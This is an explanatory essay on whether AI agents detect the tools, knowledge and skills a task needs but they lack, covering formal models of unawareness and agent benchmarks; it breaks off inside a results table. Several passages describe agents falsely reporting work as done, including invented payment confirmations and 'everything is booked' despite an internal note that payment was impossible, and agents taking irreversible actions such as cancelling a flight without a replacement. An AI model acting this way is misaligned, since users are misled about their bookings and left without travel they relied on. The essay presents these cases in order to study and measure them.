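# Whether AI Agents Notice the Tools, Knowledge and Skills They Lack

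## What an agent can lack, and what counts as noticing it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a flight search, a database query or a program that sends email. People now use agents to book travel, manage files and write code, often with little supervision. Eventually an agent will face a capability gap, meaning that its task requires a tool, a piece of knowledge or a skill it lacks. If it detects the gap, it can stop, ask the user or look for a substitute. Otherwise it carries on, and the user may learn of the problem late or not at all.

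Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel there, and to pay for both. The agent has four tools: a flight search, a hotel search, a tool that puts a reservation on hold for a day, and email. None of them can make a payment. The agent might tell the user so at once and offer to hold the flight and the room. It might search, compare and place holds for twenty steps before finding out that it cannot pay. It might claim to have paid and invent a confirmation number. Or it might place the holds, which lapse the next day, and tell the user that the trip is booked because it never considered that payment is a separate step that needs a tool.

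*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar case, a task that needs an interface named Payment_API in an environment without one, and calls such a task infeasible. In its illustration, an agent that stopped early used less than a tenth of the computation needed to keep reasoning and calling tools until the task failed. The harm can be worse than wasted computation. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that were asked to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The models cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, and left the user with no flight.

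### How an agent learns which tools it has

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To search for flights, for example, it writes a structured request. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, any test of an agent therefore tests the harness and the model together.

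The model finds out which tools it has by reading the tool list, a set of definitions in its system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's request. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a manual for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how the list is made. For each tool, the developer writes a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the values the tool expects that marks which are required. Anthropic's software then inserts these definitions into the system prompt.

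A model may know from its training that software can charge a credit card without knowing whether this particular harness offers such software. The tool list contains only the tools that are available, so the agent has to work out that the trip involves paying, look for a tool that takes payment, and infer from not finding one that it can't pay. Developers can make this easier by stating what a tool doesn't do. Anthropic advises them to include a tool's limitations in its description, and its sample description of a stock-price tool ends with a statement that the tool provides no other information about the company. If the description of the hold tool ended with "does not take payment", the agent would have very little left to infer.

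### Tools, knowledge and skills

When a tool is missing, the agent usually has all the evidence before its first step, because the prompt contains both the request and the tool list. An agent that overlooks the gap has failed to compare them. However, a listed tool may not work. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) counts a tool as unavailable when its function is obsolete or its server does not respond. The agent then gets the evidence only after calling the tool, either as an error message or as a wrong result with no error message. A missing tool also matters only if the agent has no other way to do the task. An agent without a payment tool, for example, might use a web browser to pay on the hotel's own site. Cheng and colleagues object that earlier tests removed or swapped tools without checking which ones a task depended on, so an agent could often reach the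 goal another way.

An agent can lack information that the user left out, or a fact about the world that the model never learned or that has changed since its training. If the user leaves out the travel dates and the hold tool's input schema has a required field for the departure date, that field stays empty. But the schema may have no field for what is missing. If the traveller uses a wheelchair and has not mentioned it, every field can be filled in and the room can still be unsuitable. When the model lacks a fact about the world, such as that the hotel closed last month, nothing in the prompt lists the gap. Unless a search result happens to reveal it, the only evidence is in the model itself, in the uncertainty of its answers or in its internal activity.

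An agent can lack a skill even when it has every tool and fact it needs. It may have everything required to book six travellers from four cities on one budget, and still get the connections or the sums wrong more often than not. The agent has less evidence of this kind of gap than of a missing tool or fact. The prompt rarely includes a record of how the same model did on similar tasks, so the agent has to rely on a general estimate of its own ability or on signs of trouble as it works, such as repeated errors or a total that doesn't add up. Benchmarks can leave this kind of gap out entirely. Liu and colleagues list eight reasons for an agent to hold back, including a missing parameter, insufficient tools, a tool failure and conflicting evidence. All eight concern the request, the environment or the tools rather than the limits of the model.

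The same paper sorts its reasons by when an agent could first detect them. Of its 263 test cases, 166 contain a problem visible in the request or the tool list, and 97 contain one that an agent can find only by using the tools. If the Lisbon agent's list never had a payment tool, finding out halfway is a lapse, but if the list had one and its server was down, halfway may be the earliest that any agent could have known.

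### Known unknowns and unnoticed absences

A known unknown is a capability gap that the agent represents. Its written reasoning or internal state contains something equivalent to "I cannot pay", which the agent can report or act on. An unnoticed absence is a gap that the agent does not represent at all while it works.

The vocabulary of "unknown unknowns" has roots in weapons procurement. The OSD Historical Office, part of the US Secretary of Defense's office, describes a 1968 study for the aerospace industry in which Hudson Drake, of the contractor North American Rockwell, divided technological unknowns into two kinds. Contractors could estimate the cost of problems they knew about and believed they could solve, but not the cost of "unanticipated unknowns", such as the discovery that the C-5A transport plane needed beryllium brakes because steel ones were inadequate. In *unknown unknowns*,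 a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Lighter (2011) traced the wording to Senate hearings in 1969 and noted a possible but unconfirmed use in a social work journal in 1950.

Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked him for evidence that Iraq had tried to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He distinguished known unknowns from "the ones we don't know we don't know" (CNN, *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002). In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he recalls hearing a variant of the phrase from William Graham, a former NASA administrator, when both served on a missile commission in the late 1990s. Members of that commission worried that some intelligence briefers treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. An agent makes much the same mistake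 when it meets no sign of trouble and concludes that there is none.

A contributor to the thread that Lighter was answering remarked that what is unknown to one group may be known to another. For example, the developer who assembled the Lisbon agent's tools may know that none of them can take payment, even though the agent hasn't noticed.

An agent can fail to notice something it lacks in two ways. In the Lisbon case, it may never think of paying, or it may think of it and wrongly assume that the hold tool charges the card. In formal theory, "unawareness" means not having conceived of something, as distinct from giving it a low or zero probability, so only the agent that never thinks of paying is unaware. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) likewise separates error, which an agent holds as if it were knowledge, from unknown unknowns. It argues that designers of current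 agents reduce ignorance to uncertainty over variables the agent already represents. If the missing item is not among those variables, the agent gets no uncertainty signal and keeps acting. This is a position paper and offers no measurements to support the claim, but the Lisbon case shows why it is plausible. The agent can be correctly confident about the flight, the hotel and the dates without ever considering payment, and asking how confident it is would not necessarily lead it to do so.

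The difference between the two states is one of degree, because a question can move a gap from one to the other. Asking the Lisbon agent "Do you have the right tools?" before it starts may well lead it to make a comparison it would otherwise have skipped, even though its knowledge and tools haven't changed. Prompts differ in how much they help the agent notice the gap. A remark in the instructions that some tasks may be impossible is a faint hint, while an order to judge feasibility first is a strong one. The question "Which of your tools takes the payment?" nearly gives the agent the answer.

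Noticing is prompted when the instructions lead the agent to look for a gap, and unprompted when only the task itself could do so. The test by Cheng and colleagues measures prompted noticing, because it required every model to judge whether a task was feasible before executing it and to answer with an explicit stop signal if required tools were unavailable. Even so, GPT-5.5, the best of their nine models, carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks on average. Such results probably overstate how well an agent would notice gaps when nobody asks it to check. Prompted checks are still realistic, since a developer can write one into the harness once and have it run before every task.

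Asking an agent whether it has the right tools doesn't always reveal what it lacks. The question works on the Lisbon agent because the model already has the concept of payment and only needs to apply it. But suppose that after the model was trained, the airline began requiring every passenger to register through a separate system. The agent may go down its list and answer that it has the right tools, because it doesn't know about the new requirement. Kaur and colleagues point to this weakness in both clarifying questions and uncertainty estimates, which rely on the assumption that an agent could represent its ignorance if it paid attention to it.

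### Noticing, reporting and acting

An agent can notice a gap and do nothing about it. Psychologists draw a similar distinction within metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a loop of two processes. Monitoring produces judgments of uncertainty or progress, and control uses those judgments to plan or change strategy. For an agent that works on someone's behalf, telling that person about the gap is a further step, which can fail even when monitoring and control succeed.

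The Lisbon agent might write "no payment tool available" in its intermediate reasoning and then tell the user that everything is booked. Sometimes the harness prevents an agent from reporting what it lacks. Anthropic lets developers force a tool call on some of its models, and a model under that setting produces no explanation before the call, even if the user asks for one. (Several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject the setting.) An agent can also fail to act in time and report the problem accurately only once it can't be fixed, as happened to the traveller with the cancelled flight. Stopping or giving a warning doesn't show that an agent has noticed anything, since it may have run out of steps or may attach the same disclaimer to every answer.

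Outsiders can directly observe only an agent's messages and actions, and the messages alone are poor evidence. As Anthropic points out, a flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *AgentAbstain* therefore searches the log for calls that changed something in the environment and also has a second language model judge the agent's final message. In one task, the agent had to confirm that a policy document was the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The file's metadata gave 2024, but the official registry gave 2025. Models differed both in whether they wrote the briefing and in whether they openly declined, and all four combinations occurred. An agent passed only if it openly declined and wrote nothing.

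That is abstention, which means openly declining, asking for clarification or withholding an action because the task cannot be done properly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not count an agent as abstaining if it halts silently partway or voices doubts while carrying out the critical action. This rule is harder to apply to a Lisbon agent that holds the flight and the room, explains that it cannot pay, and asks the user to do so. Many users would prefer this to a flat refusal. Whether the agent passes a test of abstention depends on whether the test treats the hold as a critical action.

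Abstaining is evidence of awareness only if the agent does not also abstain when it could do the task. An agent that turned down every trip request would do so whether or not the payment tool was missing, yet it would get a perfect score of zero on the false continue rate, the share of infeasible tasks on which an agent carries on. *AgentAbstain* pairs each task that an agent should decline with one that it should carry out, changing only a single element, and gives credit only when the agent handles both correctly. Agents that always act or always refuse therefore score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%, so to do better an agent has to behave differently when the tool is missing.

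## Formal models of not knowing that something exists

The Lisbon agent that never thinks of paying is much like someone who has a house built without foreseeing that city rules might forbid the planned driveway. Economists study such cases because people can't write a contract clause about an event that hasn't occurred to them. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of the field, distinguishes unawareness from the more familiar conditions of risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker can list every relevant event that might happen and assign each a probability. Under ambiguity, the list is complete, but the probabilities are hard to judge. Under unawareness, the list is missing some relevant events.

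### Why unawareness is not a low probability

The probabilities of the hypotheses on a list must add up to one, which leaves none for a hypothesis that isn't on it. Svetlova and van Elst (2012) recall an objection of this kind from the economist Shackle in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*. If someone has divided their belief among five hypotheses and then thinks of a sixth, the probabilities of the original five must fall, even though no new evidence counts against them. The usual rule for learning from evidence can't account for this change because it only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list.

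A person who assigns an event probability zero has still considered it, whereas an unaware person has not. Suppose one traveller is certain that the hotel will not want payment in advance, and another has never considered when hotels take payment. Neither prepares to pay, so they behave alike. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) distinguishes them by their choices among bets. The certain traveller's choices depend on what a bet pays if the hotel does not want payment in advance, but not on what it pays if the hotel does. The unaware traveller's choices depend on neither payout. In decision theory, an event is "null" for a person whose choices ignore what happens if it occurs, and a person is unaware of an event when both the event and its negation are null.

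That test would be awkward to run, because reading the bet aloud would give the traveller the idea of advance payment. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini make a similar point in a note in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), about a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. They mean that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

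### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

In the standard model of knowledge, the modeller lists every state the world might be in, and Ω is the set of all these states. An event E is the set of states in which some statement is true, and ¬E is the set of all other states. In each state, a person considers certain states possible, and knows E if E holds in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows E, and U(E) is the set of states in which the person is unaware of E.

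For a while this model seemed able to represent unawareness. Dekel and colleagues explain why with a story about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. If a human intruder comes in the night (state *a*), the dog barks and Watson realises what has happened. If a stray dog comes (state *b*), the cat howls and he realises that too. If nobody comes (state *c*), the house is silent, but Watson draws no conclusion from the silence and still considers all three states possible. In *c* he doesn't know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he can rule out knowing it only in *b*, where he has learned that the intruder was a dog. He therefore seems unaware of the possibility of a human intruder.

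If being unaware of an event means not knowing it, not knowing that one doesn't know it, and so on at every level, then Watson is unaware of the human intruder only in state *c*. But the calculation also makes him aware of {*c*}, the event of his being unaware of the intruder. He would then be aware of being unaware of something he is supposed not to have thought of.

To exclude such results, the three economists set out axioms that any reasonable notion of unawareness should satisfy:

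- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). A person who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event E.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). A person who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The standard model adds a property named necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that people always know whatever is true in every state. Together these leave no room for unawareness:

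U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The first step follows from AU introspection, and the second follows from applying plausibility to the event U(E) instead of E. KU introspection implies that K(U(E)) is empty, so its complement, ¬K(U(E)), is all of Ω. Necessitation implies that the person knows Ω in every state, so the set of states in which they don't know it is empty.

For example, suppose a traveller is unaware of advance payment. By AU introspection, the traveller is also unaware of this unawareness. By plausibility, they then don't know that they don't know of the unawareness. But under KU introspection, "the traveller does not know of this unawareness" is true in every state, so by necessitation the traveller knows that they don't know of it, which is a contradiction.

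Giving up necessitation alone doesn't help if the model keeps monotonicity, the property that if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F), which means that a person who knows something also knows whatever follows from it. The first steps of the derivation still show that someone who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω. Every event F is a subset of Ω, so by monotonicity anyone who knew F would also know Ω. Someone who is unaware of even one event therefore knows nothing. In such a model, for example, a traveller who had overlooked advance payment would not know the name of the hotel.

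Dekel and colleagues then drop both properties and construct a three-state example that satisfies all three axioms and in which a person knows some events and is unaware of others. They reject this example because it violates a weaker requirement, that anyone who is aware of a statement should know the obvious truths about it, such as "if payment is due, payment is due". If that requirement is added to the axioms, a person who is unaware of even one event is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

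They trace the problem to using a state both as the modeller's complete description of a way the world might be and as what is meant to be a possibility as the person sees it. In the modeller's description, payment is either due or not due, but someone who has never thought of payment isn't picturing situations in which it is one or the other.

The theorem concerns a kind of model and sets no limit on what a person or a machine can notice. It gives some formal support to Kaur and colleagues' argument as it applies to agents that check themselves only by assigning probabilities to a fixed list of possible problems. But a language model isn't confined to such a list, because it can write down a possibility that nobody gave it.

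### What later models give up

Fagin and Halpern had proposed one solution in 1988, ten years before the theorem. They gave each possible world a list of the sentences the person is aware of there. In Halpern and Pucella's version, set out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, a person knows a sentence if it is true in every world they consider possible and is on the list. A traveller whose list doesn't mention payment therefore doesn't even know that payment is either due or not due. Necessitation fails, as it should for someone without the concept. The model also drops the assumption that knowledge of a sentence depends only on the set of states where it is true, since the list may include one of two equivalent sentences but not the other.

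The drawback is that the lists can contain almost anything. Halpern and Pucella show that the model can reproduce any finite set of known sentences if it allows a person to consider no world possible. The model is therefore little help in predicting gaps, though it can describe them.

The economists Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, used several state spaces instead of one, ordered from poorer to richer vocabularies. Schipper illustrates the idea with a firm worth $100 a share. Its owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would lower the share price by $20 but has never thought of a certain innovation. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation, which would add $20, but not of the lawsuit. The states in the owner's space specify only whether the lawsuit happens, and those in the buyer's specify only whether the innovation does. Each thinks the other reasons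 in a still poorer space that describes neither.

This model drops the assumption that every statement is true or false in every state, because statements about the lawsuit are neither in the buyer's states. Dropping it lets the model keep necessitation, monotonicity and, with one qualification, the three axioms. Holliday (2024) points out in *A partial-state space model of unawareness* that each space has its own empty event, so "nobody knows they are unaware of E" doesn't mean quite what it meant in the theorem, and KU introspection fails if taken literally.

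Holliday prefers to weaken plausibility. In this model, a possibility may leave open some questions that more refined possibilities settle. When the dog is silent, Watson is aware only of the coarsest possibility, which doesn't settle whether the dog barked, so the distinction between barking and not barking isn't available to him. All events still belong to one system in which "and", "or" and "not" obey the usual laws.

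The argument for weakening plausibility starts from events that nobody could know, such as one's own unawareness of something. If F is unknowable, then "the person does not know F" is true in every state, so as an event it is Ω, the set of all states. Everyone knows Ω, because everyone knows, for example, that it is either raining or not raining. Plausibility would therefore make everyone aware of every unknowable event. Holliday considers this absurd. A person can know Ω without having thought of every F for which ¬K(F) is Ω, just as a student can be familiar with a number without having thought of every other number from which it can be calculated. The weakened axiom still requires that someone unaware of E not know that they don't know E, except when ¬K(E) is Ω. With that change, the other axioms and necessitation are compatible with unawareness.

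The same paper separates being unaware from being wrong. Some earlier models define a person as unaware of E whenever they neither know E nor know that they don't know it. An investor may wrongly believe they know that a firm is profitable. They don't know it, because it is false, and they don't know that they don't know it, so the definition classes them as unaware of the firm's profitability even though they have been thinking about it. Holliday treats awareness as a separate part of the model, so the investor can be aware of the question of profit and wrong about it, perhaps because they are unaware of a sophisticated kind of fraud. Likewise, a Lisbon agent may wrongly assume that the hold tool charges the card because it has never considered that a hotel can hold a room without taking any money.

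Others doubt that the standard model needs replacing. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces may be inadequate for only one of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the single state space and changes necessitation, so that a person knows Ω only in states where they are unaware of nothing. This removes the contradiction. But Rathke also claims to prove that unawareness always violates necessitation, and the proof fails. Rathke shows that necessitation follows if people always know what they don't know, then concludes that necessitation must fail when they don't. Watson in the silent house is a counterexample, because he doesn't know what he doesn't know, yet K(Ω) = Ω.

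### Knowing that something is missing but not what

Under KU introspection, a person cannot know that they are unaware of advance payment in particular, but they can know that they are unaware of something. In logical notation, K∃*p* U*p* means that the person knows there is some *p* they are unaware of, whereas ∃*p* K U*p* would mean that there is a particular *p* they know they are unaware of. Someone planning a first trip to a new country can reasonably believe that there is some rule they are unaware of, because unfamiliar rules surprised them on every earlier trip.

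According to Schipper, Halpern and Rêgo published a logic in 2009 in which a person could know that they were unaware of something, but could not be unsure whether they were aware of everything. Their 2013 revision can represent this uncertainty, which is probably the more common state of mind. Walker (2014) offers a simpler alternative that adds ready-made statements such as "this person is aware of everything", but it can't express finer claims about how much one person has missed.

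A developer could put an agent in this state with one line of instructions, such as "Some tasks need tools you haven't thought of." The agent would then have a reason to ask the user an open question or to postpone any step it can't reverse, but it still wouldn't know that the missing tool is a payment tool.

### Looking for actions one does not know exist

An agent that knows it may be missing a useful action can look for it. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) worked out when such a search can succeed. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a reward for each move. Earlier algorithms could learn to act almost as well as possible in any MDP, but they assumed that the agent knew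 every available action from the start.

In the new model, the decision maker knows only some of the actions and has one extra action, "explore". Exploring leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. The chance of this is D(*j*, *t*), where *j* is the number of actions still to find and *t* − 1 is the number of failed attempts so far. How D changes with *t* depends on the search. D rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each spot they rule out leaves fewer to try. It stays constant for random tests in a fixed space of possibilities. It can fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, who may come to suspect after failed attempts that no proof exists.

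Suppose exactly one useful action is missing. The chance of still not having found it after *T* attempts is the product of the chances of failing each time:

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, *T*))

If D(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the product is 1/(*T* + 1), which falls towards zero as *T* grows. If D(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)², the product is (*T* + 2)/(2(*T* + 1)), which never falls below one half.

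| Attempts | Chance of not having found the action if D = 1/(*t* + 1) | Chance of not having found the action if D = 1/(*t* + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

In both cases each attempt is less likely to succeed than the one before, but the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … grows without limit for 1/(*t* + 1) and stays below one for 1/(*t* + 1)². Halpern and colleagues prove that, in general, this sum determines whether an algorithm can reliably learn to act nearly optimally. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm, URMAX, eventually earns a reward as close to the best possible as desired, with a probability as close to one as desired. If the sum is finite, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and the missing action would improve on the known ones, then no algorithm can guarantee this, even if the decision maker knows that exactly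 one action is missing and how much it is worth.

The same sum also affects how quickly the agent learns. According to *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020), learning takes a manageable (polynomial) amount of time only if the sum up to *T* grows at least as fast as a multiple of the logarithm of *T*. The case 1/(*t* + 1) just meets this condition. The paper applies the model to a humanoid robot that had to discover useful movements for itself. The robot found several ways of walking forwards and backwards, some of them efficient. Where discovery would take too long, the 2010 paper recommends that human engineers design the actions. For the Lisbon agent, that would mean a developer adding a payment tool.

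Failing to find new actions is weaker evidence that none remain than it may seem. Halpern and colleagues give an unusual example in which the chance of finding a new action on attempt *t*, when *j* actions are undiscovered, is D(*j*, *t*) = 1/(*t* + *j*), so each attempt is less likely to succeed the more actions are missing. After 100 failed attempts, there might still be 900 undiscovered actions, because with that many missing, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 90%. A decision maker who knows an upper limit on the number of actions can work out when to stop exploring, but without a limit, no number of failures is enough.

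The model covers only decision makers who suspect that something is missing. According to the paper, someone who is unaware of their own unawareness ignores the missing actions and has no reason to explore. The model also takes D as given. An agent searching a catalogue of tools might estimate D from earlier searches, but an agent that only thinks harder about the same prompt has little to base an estimate on.

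### Estimating how much remains unseen

Records of past work can also be used to estimate the chance that the next request will need something that has never come up before. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, the total probability of all the types that a sample does not contain. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the share of the sample made up of types that appear exactly once. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

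Suppose a developer has a log of 1,000 requests, and 40 of them each needed a capability that no other request in the log needed. The estimate is that about 4% of future requests (40/1,000) will need a capability the log doesn't contain. If one request is removed from the log at random, there is a 4% chance that it is one of the 40 and so needed a capability that none of the other 999 did. If the next request resembles a random one from the log, it should need a new capability about as often.

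The estimate is slightly too high on average, by less than 1/*n* for a log of *n* requests, because the removed request is compared with a log of 999 and the next real request with a log of 1,000. Chance causes larger errors. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error in the worst case is between 0.608/*n* and 0.618/*n*, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 requests and nearly eight for 100. The error should be smaller for most real logs.

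The estimate is less reliable when judged by its ratio to the true missing mass. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator gets this ratio right for every possible distribution, however large the sample. If no capability appears exactly once in the log, the estimate is zero, but the true share of requests that need an unlogged capability might be one in 2,000, or 500 a month for an agent that handles a million.

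These results assume that requests come independently from a source that doesn't change, and that each belongs to a single type. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the estimate in an argument about why language models make things up, states its bounds under the same conditions. The removal argument still works if a request needs several capabilities, provided the developer counts the requests that needed at least one thing no other request did. A changing source is a bigger problem. Last winter's log is weak evidence about a summer in which the airline starts requiring passengers to register separately. Users also adapt to an agent. Once they learn that it can't pay, they may stop asking it to, and the log will then lack the requests that would reveal the gap.

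The developer must also decide what counts as one capability. If "take a payment" is a single type, it may appear thirty times in the log and add nothing to the estimate. If the developer splits it into card payments, bank transfers and payments in instalments, one or two of these may appear only once, which raises the estimate. The log also doesn't show which capabilities the agent lacks. The agent's tool list may already include a tool for a capability that isn't in the log, and the agent may have lacked a logged capability every time it was recorded.

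Above all, the calculation assumes that someone has correctly labelled what each request needed. Biologists use the same estimate to judge how many genetic variants they have yet to see, but a sequencing machine can record a variant that nobody had thought of, while a request log contains only what people typed and what the agent did. If the Lisbon agent labels its own log, it lists only the needs it recognised for the trip, which are flight search, hotel search and reservation holds, and omits payment. If it overlooks the unusual need in 30 of the 40 requests, the estimate drops from 4% to 1%. If it overlooks all 40, the estimate drops to zero, so the log looks most complete when the agent has noticed least. The developer needs labels from someone who can see afterwards what went wrong, such as a colleague who reviews failed bookings or the traveller whose room was given away.

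## Noticing that a required tool is missing

A developer who reviews failed bookings learns what was missing after the harm is done. An agent can often learn it before its first step, by comparing the request with its tool list. For the Lisbon trip, the comparison has five steps:

1. Work out what the task requires, which is finding a flight, finding a room and paying for both.
2. Match each requirement to a tool. The two search tools cover the flight and the room.
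3. Find the requirement without a match, which is payment.
4. Rule out substitutes. The hold tool reserves a room without charging for it, and email can't move money.
5. Stop and tell the user, or ask how to proceed.

An agent that leaves payment out of step 1 will find a tool for everything on its list. If it takes "hold" to mean "book and pay", it will match payment to the wrong tool. When it considers substitutes, it may accept one that doesn't work or overlook one that does. It may also notice the gap and carry on anyway. In a test by Liu and colleagues, one model told the user that a required word-counting tool was missing and then went ahead with the later steps.

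### Early tests

*ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested separately whether a model could judge if a task was solvable, plan a solution and identify which tool was missing. Some of its 700 manually prepared test items lacked a necessary tool, and others had tools that could do less than the task needed. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 45.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 37.0. The main source of error was judging whether the task was solvable.

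Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?*, made the matching step harder by replacing the tool a request needed with one that had a similar name and description. They then asked models whether they could meet the request with the tools listed. They also asked this with the needed tool still listed, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. On requests from API-Bank, a collection of conversations built around 73 tools, GPT-4o-mini was right 88.8% of the time. Nine people who answered a sample of the questions were right 81.1% of the time. On ToolBench, which uses thousands of real tools from a public marketplace, GPT-4o-mini was right 77.7% of the time.

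The same researchers wrote a prompt that told the model to state the user's goal, identify the data or functions the goal required, look for them among the tools, and check that the user had supplied enough information. They measured its effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of impossible requests a model catches with the share of its "no" answers that are right. For Phi-3-small, a small model that had said "yes" to nearly every request on ToolBench, the score rose from 14.6 to 62.2. Most of that gain came from having the model reason before answering, since a plain instruction to do so briefly raised the score to 51.0.

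In 2025, *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* introduced FAIL-TaLMs, a test in which models answered the question "Do you have the right tools to complete the task?" In 575 tasks, a necessary tool was missing, and both "no" and "I don't know" counted as awareness of the gap. The awareness rate was 70% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 36% for Llama 70B, 6% for GPT-4o, and 2% for Llama 405B, the largest Llama model. When nothing was missing, every model answered "yes" at least 94% of the time. Most of the models therefore tended to answer "yes" whether or not a tool was missing, while Claude's answer usually changed when one was.

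GPT-4o's 6% is far below the 86.0% accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured for it on API-Bank. The tasks and the wording of the question both differed, so both numbers depend on the test as well as the model.

This may be partly because some of the withheld tools weren't needed. FAIL-TaLMs separates tools that a person could easily replace, such as one that tells a random joke, from those a person couldn't, such as a rocket simulator. Claude's awareness was 85% for the irreplaceable tools and 54% for the replaceable ones. But models could also do much of the replaceable work themselves, so a model that overlooks the missing joke tool can still tell a joke. GPT-4o completed 44% of the tasks when the missing tool was replaceable and 11% when it was irreplaceable.

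### How FeasiGen makes a task impossible

Cheng and colleagues built a pipeline, FeasiGen, that looks for the tools a task depends on and removes them, to make sure that a missing tool matters. They started from four collections in which every task comes with a fixed tool list: API-Bank; BFCL, which contains function calls of varying length; StableToolBench, which uses a large set of real-world tools; and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines.

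GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the original tasks, and the pipeline recorded which tools they called when they succeeded. Let *T* be a task's tool list and *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₖ the sets of tools in its successful runs. The critical tools *C* are those that appear in every successful run, and the agent under test sees only the remaining list *T*′:

*C* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₖ

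*T*′ = *T* \ *C*

Suppose the Lisbon agent did have a payment tool. One model searches for a flight and a hotel and pays. Another does the same but places a hold before paying, and a third also sends a confirmation by email. All three used the flight search, the hotel search and the payment tool, so FeasiGen would remove those tools and leave only the hold tool and email. An agent would almost certainly notice that it can't search for flights. The original Lisbon problem, where everything works except payment, is harder. But many FeasiGen tasks have only one tool removed, including 187 of the 283 in a sample that people checked.

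That check was necessary because three models may all use a tool out of habit, even when the task doesn't require it. Two annotators independently judged whether any remaining tool could do the work of the missing ones. They agreed on 95.8% of the tasks and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed that 268 of the 283 tasks (94.7%) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, another tool could do the same job. For example, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. The annotators gave no clear reason for the last five.

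FeasiGen produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 originals. Cheng and colleagues write that they kept only tasks that all the models had completed with the same critical tools, but this doesn't fit their other figures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 16.4% of the 165 original τ-bench tasks, or about 27, but the benchmark has 107 infeasible τ-bench tasks. The researchers may have made several versions of one task, or counted success more loosely when they collected the runs. Annotators confirmed 28 of the 30 τ-bench tasks they examined, which offers some reassurance.

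### How often models carried on

If *y* is the true status of a task and *ŷ* is the agent's decision, the false continue rate (FCR) is a conditional probability:

FCR = P(*ŷ* = feasible | *y* = infeasible)

GPT-5.5 carried on with 106 of the 445 infeasible BFCL tasks (23.8%). Its overall rate of 23.5% is the unweighted average of its rates on the four collections, so the 107 τ-bench tasks count as much as the 445 BFCL tasks. Pooling all 1,036 tasks lowers the overall rate from 23.5% to 21.5% for GPT-5.5, and from 73.9% to 65.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, the worst of the nine models.

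The table gives the averages that Cheng and colleagues report, with token counts in thousands. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The last column combines the other figures to estimate the cost of 100 infeasible tasks.

| Model | Success on original tasks | False continue rate | Tokens when it stops | Tokens when it carries on and fails | Tokens per 100 infeasible tasks |
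|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1.3 | 6.0 | 240 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 223 |
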